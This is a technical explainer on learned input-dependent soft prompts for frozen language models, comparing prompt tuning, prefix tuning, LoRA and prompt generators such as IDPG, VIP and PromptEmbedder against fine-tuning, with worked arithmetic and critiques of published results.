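# Learned input-dependent prompts for frozen language models

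## Frozen models, soft prompts and fine-tuning

Learned input-dependent prompts adapt a large language model to new tasks without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model to predict text. The usual method, fine-tuning, changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the task. With input-dependent prompts, the developer keeps the model frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed, and trains a second, much smaller neural network called a prompt generator. For each input, the generator produces a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors that the frozen model processes together with the input's text.

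### How a prompt acts on a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that may be 4,096 numbers long in a mid-sized model. The rest of the model works only with these vectors, one for each position in the text.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions. The model computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. The vectors computed at each position and layer are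 called hidden states. Anything placed at the front of the sequence supplies keys and values to every later position, so it can affect the rest of the computation without changing any weights.

The model uses the output of its last layer to compute a probability for each token that might come next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that did come next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The losses for all the tokens in an answer y to an input x add up to −log p(y | x).

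### Hard prompts, soft prompts and prompt tuning

A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens that form an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples. It needs no training, but in the early years it was much less accurate than fine-tuning. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) cites a score of 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-understanding tasks, for OpenAI's GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. A fine-tuned version of Google's T5, one-sixteenth the size, scored 89.3. Hard prompts are also awkward to improve automatically, because nobody can change a word slightly and check whether the loss falls slightly.

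A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors that the model receives alongside the embeddings of the text. These vectors need not match any word. The token embeddings of any hard prompt form an equivalent soft prompt, but most soft prompts have no equivalent in words. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to their trained vectors and found tight clusters of words with similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompts as sequences made little sense to a reader.

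Prompt tuning means training one soft prompt for a task and using it unchanged for every input. Write P for the prompt and θ for the model's weights. Given N training examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, prompt tuning solves

min over P of (1/N) Σᵢ −log p_θ(yᵢ | P, xᵢ), with θ fixed.

Training a soft prompt P requires backpropagation through the whole model, even though the model's weights θ are fixed. The prompt enters at the bottom of the network and the loss is computed at the top, so by the chain rule the gradient is a product with a factor for each layer. Each factor depends on that layer's frozen weights and current hidden states. The computer therefore runs the model forwards, keeps the intermediate results in memory, and works backwards to the input. *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022) describes how this differs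 from ordinary training only in that the prompt vectors alone are updated. This reduces the memory the optimiser needs, because it no longer tracks billions of weights. Because the method still needs a backward pass through the model, someone who can only send text to a model through a company's interface cannot train a soft prompt this way.

The prompt is small compared with the model. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues, 2022) used prompts of 400 vectors with AI21's J1-Large, a model with 7 billion weights and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Such a prompt has 400 × 4,096 = 1,638,400 trained numbers, or about 0.02% of the model's size. The space it takes up in the input is a bigger drawback, because J1-Large can process only 2,048 positions at a time and the prompt leaves 400 fewer for the text.

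### Prefix tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning

Prompt tuning adds trained vectors only at the input, whereas *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adds them at every layer. It supplies the keys and values directly for a few positions at the start of the sequence, while in prompt tuning the model computes them from the prompt's embeddings. Training these numbers directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated them from a smaller matrix using a helper network, which they discarded after training. They then needed to store only the prefix, about 250,000 numbers for a task of describing restaurant data in sentences. On that task, the full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written reference texts. Ten trained vectors at the input alone scored 62.2, and twenty did no better.

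*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weights during training and learns an update to them. It replaces a d × k weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. Only A and B are trained. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and r = 4, A and B together contain 32,768 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. On GPT-3, the stored file for a task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can also add BA into W₀ before deployment, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original and accepts inputs of the same length.

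Full fine-tuning trains every weight, so the developer has to store a complete new model for each task. Hu and colleagues ran all of these methods on GPT-3, a rare comparison on a single large model. In WikiSQL, the model writes a database query that matches a question in English, and in MultiNLI it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | What training changes | Trained numbers (millions) | WikiSQL accuracy (%) | MultiNLI accuracy (%) |
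|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 175,256 | 73.8 | 89.5 |
| LoRA | Thin matrices added to weight matrices | 4.7 | 73.4 | 91.7 |
| Prefix tuning | Vectors at every layer | 20.2 | 70.1 | 89.5 |
| Prompt tuning | Vectors at the input | 3.2 | 63.1 | 88.6 |

Prompt tuning scored within a point of full fine-tuning when the answer was one of three labels, but more than ten points lower when the answer was a database query. Adding more vectors did not close the gap, and accuracy dropped markedly beyond 256. Hu and colleagues suspected that a long run of unfamiliar vectors makes the input too different from the model's original training data.

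Soft prompts have one practical advantage over a merged LoRA. Because a prompt is part of the input, a server can attach a different one to each request in a batch. LoRA matrices merged into the weights apply to every request in the batch.

### Scale, and what happened after 2021

Lester and colleagues produced the result that made soft prompts look like a rival to fine-tuning. They took T5 in five sizes, trained a separate 100-vector prompt for each SuperGLUE task, and compared the scores with those of fully fine-tuned copies. Prompt tuning scored clearly lower on the small models. The gap narrowed as the models grew and was gone at 11 billion parameters, even though prompt tuning trained over 20,000 times fewer parameters per task. At that size, even a single vector gave strong results. Lester and Constant's intuitive explanation is that a larger model needs less of a push to perform a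 given task.

The result depended on more than scale. T5's original training had taught it to fill gaps in text between special marker tokens, and most of the five models responded badly to prompts after that training. On many tasks the mid-sized ones never produced a valid label. Lester and colleagues first had to continue T5's training on ordinary text, for a tenth as many steps as the original run. The result also came from SuperGLUE, which mostly calls for short answers from a fixed list, and prompt tuning did well on that kind of task with GPT-3 too. On WikiSQL, however, prompt tuning still fell far short of fine-tuning with GPT-3, which is sixteen times larger than the biggest T5.

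Later attempts to use prompt tuning often went poorly. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) could not get reasonable accuracy from it on a 3-billion-parameter relative of T5, despite trying various settings. Accuracy swung wildly during training, and they suspected an optimisation problem. However, they had only 20 to 70 training examples per dataset, and their model was smaller than the size at which Lester and colleagues had seen the gap with fine-tuning close.

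Soft prompts look even worse in *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025), a broader and more recent test that trained seven methods on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct across 27 datasets. LoRA averaged 80.1, prompt tuning 50.0 and prefix tuning 45.9, though I would not take 50.0 as the best prompt tuning can do.

Belanec and colleagues gave every method the same learning rate (the size of each training step), 0.00005. Lester and colleagues had used 0.3 for prompt tuning, and Lester and Constant reported that a large value was important. The optimisers differ, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the scores look like those of a prompt that training hardly changed. On a test of spotting duplicate questions, the untrained model scored 0.5, the prompt-tuned model 0.7 and LoRA 88.2. The low learning rate is a weaker explanation for prefix tuning's results, since 0.00005 was also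 Li and Liang's default.

Practitioners have favored LoRA, the easier method. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that the use of prefix tuning has declined sharply, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as the standard and prompt tuning and prefix tuning as niche. LoRA, too, sometimes performs worse than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites careful comparisons in which LoRA trails by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

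### From one prompt to a prompt for each input

All the soft prompts so far are constant, meaning that the same P precedes every input. A constant prompt can still have different effects on different inputs because attention mixes it with the text, just as the fixed instruction "reply in the language of the question" can produce replies in different languages. But a single P has to serve every input, and the best prompt for summarising a news story may be a poor one for judging whether two questions match.

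Levine and colleagues ran into this when they trained one frozen model on 55 datasets at once. A single shared prompt fell short of fine-tuning, and they conjectured that the sharing was to blame. Their remedy was to replace the constant P with a function of the input, P(x). If φ stands for the weights of the prompt generator, the training problem becomes

min over φ of (1/N) Σᵢ −log p_θ(yᵢ | P_φ(xᵢ), xᵢ), with θ fixed.

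The gradient flows back through the frozen model to the prompt, as before, and then into the generator. After training, the generator computes the prompt for each new input in one pass, without further optimisation.

Levine and colleagues measured how much the generated prompts varied, using cosine distance, which is zero for vectors that point the same way. Within the same dataset, prompts for two examples were about 0.03 apart when the task was worded the same way and 0.07 apart when the wording differed. Between datasets, the distance was 0.17. So the prompts depended mostly on the task and only slightly on the individual example.

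The input-dependent prompts also scored higher than the shared prompt. This comparison, which replaces the generator's output with one learned soft prompt, is a constant-prefix control. Here it leaves some doubt about what caused the higher score, because the generator had about 25 million trained parameters and a pretrained text encoder, while the shared prompt had 1.6 million parameters.

### Elicitation and teaching

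Suppose two colleagues write all their emails in English. One grew up in Lisbon and would reply in fluent Portuguese after a one-line request. The other has never studied Portuguese and would need a few years of lessons to do the same. The request would elicit a skill the first colleague already has, whereas the lessons would teach the second a new one. Their emails look the same before the request or the lessons.

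Elicitation means getting a language model to show a capability that it has but does not show by default, while teaching means using training to give it a capability it lacks. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning can do either, and that a model with a latent capability can score the same before training as a model without it. A rise in accuracy after training therefore does not show whether fine-tuning elicited the capability or taught it.

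Anyone judging a model's safety needs to know whether a skill it fails to show is absent or latent. If a model fails a test of planning a cyberattack because it lacks the skill, an attacker would need enough data and computing power to teach it, whereas a little training might bring out a latent skill. *Bits That Count* finds that a single training example can sometimes unlock a large share of a model's best performance when the capability is already there. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release, which means that the tests before release had scored those models too low.

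Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists soft prompts among the things an evaluator can train when looking for a particular dangerous skill. If the skill appears, this doesn't prove that the frozen model already had it, because the soft prompt has trained parameters of its own, and a prompt generator has many more.

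## How a small network turns an input into a soft prompt

A prompt generator with weights φ maps an input x to an array P(x) = g(x; φ), in which each row is one prompt vector. The rows must be as wide as the frozen model's token embeddings because the model processes them as if they were tokens. The number of rows is the same for every input, so a short question and a long report get prompts of the same shape.

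### Encoding, pooling, projection and insertion

Most generators begin with an encoder that turns the text into one vector per token. The encoder can be a separate pretrained network, the frozen model itself, or a table of word vectors. SoftCoT and INTACT, two later designs, start from a language model's hidden states.

A longer text gives more vectors, so the generator next has to pool them into a fixed number. The simplest way is to average them. Some generators keep only the vector at one chosen position. Others learn how much weight to give each token, as the cross-attention network in Levine and colleagues' generator does. We call the pooled vector h.

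Two small layers then convert h into a prompt:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

P(x) = reshape(W₂z + b₂)

The first layer shrinks h to a shorter vector z, called the bottleneck. The function σ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer expands z into a list of all the numbers in the prompt, and the reshape step cuts that list into rows. If h has e entries, z has m, and the prompt has t vectors of width d, the two layers contain m(e + 1) + td(m + 1) trained numbers. The second term is usually much larger. For example, five vectors of width 1,024 require 5,120 outputs, each with m weights and a bias, so developers keep m small.

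The finished prompt goes in front of the text's embeddings, into a single later layer, or into every layer as in prefix tuning.

Training adjusts φ to lower the next-token loss while θ stays fixed. For a single example with prompt vectors p₁ to p_t, the loss is L = −log p_θ(y | g(x; φ), x), and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂φ = Σⱼ (∂pⱼ/∂φ)ᵀ ∂L/∂pⱼ.

The factor ∂L/∂pⱼ measures how the loss changes as prompt vector j changes. Backpropagation through the frozen model computes it, exactly as in prompt tuning. Prompt tuning then updates the vector directly. A generator has no stored vector to update, so the gradient is multiplied by ∂pⱼ/∂φ to give the gradient for the generator's weights. Because the same weights produce the prompts for every input, a trained generator can produce a useful prompt for a text outside its training data, but different examples can also push the weights in opposite directions.

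### A generator small enough to check by hand

Suppose the encoder is a table of word vectors of width 4, the bottleneck has width 2, and the frozen model has width 6 and receives two prompt vectors. In the table, "the" and "was" both have the vector (1, 0, 1, 0), "soup" has (0, 0, 2, 0), "cold" has (2, 0, 0, 4), and "great" has (0, 4, 0, 2). The rows of W₁ are (1, −1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0, 0), and b₁ is zero.

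The second layer has 12 outputs. Its bias b₂ and the two columns of W₂, here called u and v, each hold 12 numbers, which can be written as two rows of six:

- b₂ = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0)
- u = (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5)
- v = (0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0)

| Step | Trained numbers | "the soup was cold" | "great soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | 0 | 4 × 4 array | 2 × 4 array |
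| Average | 0 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 1, 1) |
| Shrink to 2, apply ReLU | 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Expand to 12, reshape to 2 × 6 | 12 × 2 + 12 = 36 | (2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Insert before the text | 0 | 6 × 6 array | 4 × 6 array |

The generator has 46 trained numbers. Twelve of them are the entries of b₂, which the generator adds to every prompt regardless of the input. If W₂ were zero, both sentences would get b₂ as their prompt, and the method would reduce to prompt tuning.

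Every prompt this generator can produce is b₂ plus a multiple of u and a multiple of v. The prompt has 12 entries but can vary in only two directions, one for each entry of the bottleneck. For "the soup was cold", the second bottleneck entry is zero, so the gradient for v is also zero, and a training step on that sentence alone changes b₂ and u but not v.

### IDPG

In *IDPG* (short for instance-dependent prompt generation), Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a generator of this kind for RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million weights that classifies and compares texts rather than writing them. In the simplest version, RoBERTa is also the encoder. It first processes the sentence to produce a vector of width 1,024. The generator turns this vector into five prompt vectors, and RoBERTa processes the sentence again with the prompt attached. A developer can avoid the extra pass by storing the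 sentence vectors, which are the same for every task.

The main version supplies prompts to all 24 layers. A separate generator for each layer would require 24 times as many parameters, so the layers share W₁, W₂ and b₁, and only the final bias b₂ differs between them. At each layer the generator takes the previous layer's output as input, though giving it the same sentence vector at every layer worked about as well.

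Wu and colleagues then made the shared matrices cheaper. With a bottleneck of width 16, W₁ is a 16 × 1,024 matrix and would normally have 16,384 trained entries. They build it as

W₁ = Σᵢ Aᵢ ⊗ Bᵢ, for i from 1 to 16,

where each Aᵢ is 16 × 16 and each Bᵢ is 1 × 64. The Kronecker product ⊗ replaces every entry of Aᵢ with a copy of Bᵢ multiplied by that entry, which fills out the full 16 × 1,024 shape. Training now sets only 4,096 numbers in the A matrices and 1,024 in the B matrices. The same construction reduces W₂ from 81,920 numbers to 9,216. With the 16 entries of b₁, the shared part comes to 14,352.

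The final biases add 24 × 5 × 1,024 = 122,880 parameters, for a total of 137,232, or about 0.04% of the size of RoBERTa-Large. Wu and colleagues write the total as 134K, evidently using K to mean 1,024. Their count excludes a small classification layer, which every method in their comparison also trains.

Nine-tenths of the trained parameters are therefore constant prompts. P-tuning v2, a form of prefix tuning that Wu and colleagues used as a baseline, also trains five constant vectors at each of 24 layers, for a total of 122,880 parameters. IDPG in effect adds a 14,352-parameter input-dependent adjustment to P-tuning v2.

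| Method | Where the prompt enters | Trained numbers | Average score, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | No prompt | 355 million | 92.2 |
| Prompt tuning, 5 vectors | Input | 5,120 | 88.8 |
| Prompt tuning, 134 vectors | Input | 137,216 | 85.4 |
| IDPG, input only | Input | 107,776 | 89.0 |
| P-tuning v2 | Every layer | 122,880 | 90.3 |
| IDPG | Every layer | 137,232 | 91.9 |

The ten tasks cover sentiment, opinion, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. IDPG beat ordinary prompt tuning by 3.1 points and P-tuning v2 by 1.6. The 3.1-point gain overstates the generator's contribution, because P-tuning v2 gets 1.5 of those points just by putting constant vectors at every layer. When Wu and colleagues inserted generated prompts only at the input, they scored 0.2 points higher than prompt tuning but trained about 21 times as many parameters.

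IDPG's 1.6-point average gain over P-tuning v2 is better evidence that adapting to the input helps, since the two methods differ by so few parameters. IDPG scored higher on all ten tasks. However, the average gain falls to 1.2 points without RTE, a small entailment dataset on which P-tuning v2 varied by 4.3 points between runs. IDPG's lead was also only 0.2 points when each task had 1,000 training examples.

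*Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting* (2024) gives a cleaner control, because the two versions it compared had the same design and the same number of weights. Both used a generator to make language models reproduce passages from their training data. One generator received the real input, while the control received the same meaningless sequence every time, the first tokens in the model's vocabulary. The generator with real input did better in every setting tested.

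IDPG averaged 0.3 points less than full fine-tuning but scored higher on five of the ten tasks. It lost by the most on detecting duplicate questions (86.2 against 91.0), the task with the most training examples (363,846), and won by the most on customer reviews (93.2 against 90.7), the task with the fewest (1,775). This is consistent with the idea that training every weight helps mainly when there is plenty of data. All ten tasks require only a label or a similarity score, so the results give little evidence of how the methods compare on writing longer answers.

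A strong encoder mattered surprisingly little. Wu and colleagues replaced RoBERTa's sentence vector with an average of GloVe vectors, and the average score fell only from 91.9 to 91.6. GloVe gives each word the same vector in every context, and averaging ignores word order. Knowing roughly which words are present was apparently enough for most of the gain on these tasks.

### Letting some words count for more

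An average gives "not" and "the" equal weight. *Leveraging Self-Attention for Input-Dependent Soft Prompting in LLMs* (Muppidi, Nandy and Bandyopadhyay, 2025) adds a trained attention layer before the averaging step so that the generator can learn which words matter for the task. The method, ID-SPAM, then uses a bottleneck like IDPG's to produce ten vectors and inserts them at just one layer of the frozen model.

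On six tasks from GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, ID-SPAM averaged 88.1 with RoBERTa-Large, compared with 80.0 for prompt tuning and 91.5 for full fine-tuning. Some of the gain over prompt tuning comes from the choice of layer, which Muppidi and colleagues searched for separately. Inserting the prompt around the middle of the model worked best. Near the top, few layers remain for the prompt to act on, and a prompt made from raw word embeddings fits poorly with the heavily processed vectors there. Another method that inserts its prompt partway up averaged 85.1, so ID-SPAM leads the closest soft-prompt methods by about three points, compared with about eight over prompt tuning.

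ID-SPAM also beat LoRA, which averaged 87.6, but this LoRA baseline looks weak. It scored 78.7 on RTE, almost ten points below full fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues had found that LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning on GPT-3.

### Changing the text's own embeddings

Some inputs, such as the restaurant record "name[The Punter], food[Indian]", look nothing like the text a model trained on. In *Input-Tuning*, An, Li and colleagues (2022) suspected that this mismatch explains many of prompt tuning's failures, and tested this by rewriting inputs by hand. When the task was to turn database expressions into English, prompt tuning reached 94.1% of fine-tuning's score. The figure rose to 97.1% when they rewrote the expressions in near-English, and fell to 89.3% when they replaced the function names with romanised Chinese.

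Their method learns the rewriting. It changes each token's embedding xᵢ to

xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢW₁)W₂

and puts an ordinary constant soft prompt in front. W₂ starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified text. Strictly speaking this is not a prompt generator, since the part that depends on the input alters the text's embeddings instead of adding vectors. It does show how much a small network in front of a frozen model can do. On restaurant descriptions with T5-Large, Input-Tuning scored 68.7 BLEU, against 64.5 for prompt tuning and 68.1 for fine-tuning. On French-to-English translation it closed less than half of the gap, with 31.7 against 29.6 and 34.5.

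An and colleagues deliberately kept the small network weak. It handles each token separately, so it cannot translate a sentence by itself. When they replaced it with a self-attention layer, which can combine information across the sentence, scores fell. The researchers think the stronger network did more of the task itself and made less use of the frozen model. The attention layer may simply have been harder to train, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

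### Restricting the prompts a generator can write

Bhardwaj, Saha and colleagues (2022) argue in *Vector-Quantized Input-Contextualized Soft Prompts for Natural Language Understanding* that when a generator is unconstrained, small differences between inputs lead to erratic differences between prompts, and the frozen model cannot adapt to this noise. Their method, VIP, limits the generator's possible outputs with a codebook of 1,000 learned vectors.

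VIP passes 100 constant prompt vectors through a small transformer together with the input's embeddings, so the output vectors depend on the input. It measures the distance from each output vector to every entry in a shared codebook, then draws ten entries at random, with nearer ones more likely. It averages the ten and adds the result to the original constant vector. Similar inputs therefore tend to get similar prompts.

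With T5-Base, VIP averaged 69.1 on SuperGLUE, compared with 67.7 for prompt tuning and 74.2 for full fine-tuning. Without the codebook, VIP scored 66.7, so in this setup an unrestricted generator did worse than no generator. The codebook adds 768,000 numbers, and VIP has about nine times as many trained parameters as prompt tuning. As evidence that size alone doesn't explain VIP's gain, Bhardwaj and colleagues report that longer constant prompts lowered prompt tuning's score and that smaller versions of VIP still beat it.

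### Learning where the prompt goes

The generator can also use the same prompt vectors for every input and choose only their position. *Position Really Matters* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) splits a prompt of 20 vectors, placing some before the text and the rest after it. A one-layer network takes the input and scores the 21 possible split points. Vectors after the text can influence how the model processes it because T5's encoder lets every position attend to every other.

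Picking the highest score is an all-or-nothing choice, so it has no useful gradient. Yang and colleagues get around this with Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it computes the gradient as if the choice had been a smooth softmax over all 21 options.

On five SuperGLUE tasks with T5-Large, prompts placed in front of the input averaged 75.7. Learning one split of the prompt per task raised the average to 80.7, and choosing a split for each input raised it to 82.7. This improvement is less solid than it looks, because nearly two-thirds of it comes from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task on which the ordinary prompt scored just 58.0. With 16 vectors instead of 20, the ordinary prompt scored 79.2 on that task, so the 20-vector run seems to have gone wrong. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with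 four vectors, choosing a position for each input gave 76.5, less than the 78.6 from leaving the prompt in front. On the larger T5-XL, choosing a position for each input gained half a point.

### A language model as the generator

*PromptEmbedder* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the small generator with a complete language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen reads an instruction describing the task, such as finding passages that answer a question, and produces five soft vectors for the frozen model. The frozen model then turns a text into a single vector that a search engine can compare with other vectors.

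Qwen computes its probabilities for the next token and averages all the token embeddings in its vocabulary, weighted by those probabilities. Picking a single token, as language models normally do, would block the gradient. Qwen adds the averaged embedding to its input and runs again. The last hidden state from each run becomes one prompt vector. After five rounds, a trained matrix converts the vectors to the frozen model's width, and they go between the instruction and the text. Training updates this matrix and a LoRA inside Qwen.

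On a benchmark of 41 datasets with Llama-3.2-1B as the frozen model, PromptEmbedder scored 61.2, against 50.9 for prompt tuning and 63.7 for LoRA applied to Llama itself. With three larger models, it came within about two points of LoRA. But its prompts depend only on the instruction, so every text in a dataset gets the same five vectors. These results show the value of a prompt for each task but don't test a separate prompt for each text.

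A bigger generator did not help much. Increasing its size from 0.6 to 8 billion weights raised the score with Mistral-7B from 65.2 to 65.7 and slightly lowered it with an 8-billion-weight Llama. The learned prompts also transferred between models. Tsai and colleagues trained the system on Llama-3.1-8B, then moved it to Qwen2.5-7B by training one new matrix. It scored 64.0, about the same as when trained on Qwen2.5-7B from the start.

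They also report using 36 to 40% less memory than LoRA. The saving probably comes from not having to compute or store what is needed to update matrices inside the frozen model. They attribute it to sending no gradients through the frozen model, but that cannot be the reason, because their training method does send gradients through it.

### Where generators break

A bottleneck can be too narrow to carry the information the prompt needs. In the toy example, a bottleneck of width 1 would let prompts differ in only one direction. In practice, the minimum workable width seems to be small. Wu and colleagues cut IDPG's bottleneck from 256 to 16 and lost only 0.1 to 0.2 points. They did not report results for narrower bottlenecks.

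The pooling step, which comes before the bottleneck, can also lose information. When Muppidi and colleagues removed ID-SPAM's attention layer and averaged the raw embeddings, scores on three tasks fell by 3.8 to 5.9 points. This seems to conflict with IDPG's good results from averaged GloVe vectors. One difference is that most of IDPG's trained parameters are constant prompts at every layer, which still work when the input vector is crude. ID-SPAM inserts its prompt at one layer, and its attention layer probably holds most of its 3.5 million trained parameters, so removing that layer takes away much more than the weighting of words.

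Unstable training is the more serious problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues rebuilt an IDPG-style generator for T5-Base, with prompts at the input only, and it averaged 57.0 on SuperGLUE, more than ten points below prompt tuning. On one task it scored 37.6, with a standard deviation of 28.4 over three runs. IDPG itself used a larger model, a trained classification layer and much shorter prompts, so this is not a direct test of it, but the result suggests that IDPG's stability depends partly on those choices. Even in the original setting, small changes could lower scores sharply. Adding the sentence vector to each prompt vector or normalising the output barely affected the single-layer version, but doing both cut its average from 86.1 to 77.8.

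Generators can also fail without an obvious drop in accuracy. Without the codebook, Bhardwaj and colleagues' generator often produced the same prompt for every input. The toy generator would do this if training shrank W₂ to zero, or if ReLU zeroed both bottleneck entries for every input. Such a generator takes as much compute to run as a working one but does no more than prompt tuning. Comparing the prompts across inputs, as Levine and colleagues did with cosine distance, can reveal the failure.

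Learning several features of the prompt for each input at once lowers performance. With T5-Base, Yang and colleagues averaged 72.9 when they learned only the prompt's position for each input. When they also learned a different mixture of prompt vectors for each input, the average fell to 64.6, which they attributed to harder optimisation.

No single prompt length works best everywhere. For T5-Base with constant prompts, Yang and colleagues found that the average score peaked at 68.4 with eight vectors and fell steadily to 62.0 with 32. An and colleagues found that a short prompt was enough for restaurant descriptions and a longer one could hurt, while translation from French benefited from more vectors. PromptEmbedder gained almost nothing beyond five vectors. In *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting*, results improved quickly from about five to 25 vectors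 and levelled off between 50 and 75.

Learning the prompt length for each input has not beaten trying several fixed lengths. It raised Yang and colleagues' T5-Large average from 75.7 to 77.1, but the best of six fixed lengths scored 78.6. This is partly because their method sets unwanted vectors to zero instead of removing them, and a zero vector still takes a share of the model's attention, which leaves less for the text and the rest of the prompt.

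## Accuracy, cost and forgetting compared with fine-tuning

Most of the generators described so far serve one task at a time. Levine and colleagues used theirs to prompt one frozen model for 55 datasets at once, and compared the result with a larger model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same datasets.

### The AI21 experiment

The frozen model was AI21's J1-Large, which has 7 billion weights. The prompt generator begins with the T5-Base encoder, which has about 110 million weights and is also frozen. The encoder is adapted to this task by its own small soft prompt, which has 330,000 trained numbers.

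The encoder turns the input into one vector of width 768 per token. A cross-attention layer with a fixed set of queries then converts this variable-length sequence into a fixed number of vectors. Each query produces one vector, a weighted average of the encoder's outputs. Two self-attention layers mix information across these vectors, and a 768 × 4,096 matrix widens each one to fit J1-Large. The three attention layers have about 7 million trained weights each and the matrix has 3 million, for a total of about 25 million.

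Levine and colleagues say the generator adds about 0.3% to the frozen model's parameters. That is roughly right for the trained part, whose 25 million parameters are 0.36% of J1-Large's 7 billion. But it leaves out the generator's frozen encoder, which takes up memory and has to run on every input. With the encoder, the generator has 135 million parameters, or 1.9% of J1-Large, which is still small but about six times the published figure.

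The training data came from P3, a public collection of 62 datasets. Each dataset has several templates, which are different wordings of the same task, such as "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" The comparison model, T0++, is a version of T5 with 11 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned on 55 of these datasets.

Levine and colleagues first tried prompts of 100, 200, 300 and 400 vectors, with three learning rates for each. Each run lasted 125,000 steps of 32 examples. That is 4 million examples, a tenth of T0++'s training. The 400-vector prompt did best, so they continued that run until its average score on development data (held-out examples used to choose settings) matched T0++'s. This took roughly 20 million examples, about half of T0++'s training data.

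The frozen model with its generator averaged an F1 score of 61.9 on the test data, compared with 61.6 for T0++. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

| Type of task | T0++, fine-tuned | J1-Large, frozen, with generator |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 84.6 | 91.9 |
| Paraphrase identification | 62.9 | 66.8 |
| Questions answered from memory | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Sentence completion | 49.3 | 49.6 |
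| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Topic classification | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| Answers copied from a passage | 28.5 | 26.0 |
| Summarization | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Structured data to text | 57.9 | 50.7 |
| Average over datasets | 61.6 | 61.9 |

The frozen model's clear wins are on tasks where the output is a label, and its biggest losses are on tasks where it must write text. Hu and colleagues found a similar split on GPT-3, where prompt tuning came close to fine-tuning on labels but not on database queries. Using a generator with 25 million parameters does not seem to have fixed this weakness at writing text, although T0++'s different design could also explain why its summaries are better.

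On development data, the single soft prompt shared by all 55 datasets peaked at 61.7 with 300 vectors, while the generator reached 63.1 with 400. The generator's input-dependent prompts scored slightly higher at every length, by 1.6 points at 100 vectors, 0.8 at 200, 0.6 at 300 and 1.6 at 400. T0++ averaged 65.5 on the development sets, so even the shared prompt came within four points of it.

Since the generated prompts varied mostly from one dataset to another, the generator may have worked mainly by recognising the task. Tuning a separate prompt for each of the 55 datasets could test this, but Levine and colleagues did not report such an experiment. Those prompts would contain 90 million trained parameters in total, over three times as many as the generator, and somebody would have to label each input with its dataset.

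### How much the tie with T0++ shows

Levine and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is often unnecessary, but the two systems they compare differ in much more than whether the weights changed.

| Difference | T0++ | J1-Large with generator | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 11 billion | 7 billion, plus 135 million | T0++ |
| Pretraining | 1.1 trillion tokens | 300 billion tokens | T0++ |
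| Design | Separate encoder and decoder | Decoder only | T0++, in Levine and colleagues' view |
| Room for text | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 1,648 tokens for both | J1-Large, slightly |
| Training examples | Full run | About half | T0++ |

The frozen system can take longer inputs than T0++, but Levine and colleagues reduced this advantage by discarding the few training examples that were too long for T0++. Most of the remaining differences favour T0++, which makes the tie more impressive. However, they stopped training when the frozen system caught up with T0++ on development data, so a close result on the test data was likely, and more training might have put the frozen system ahead.

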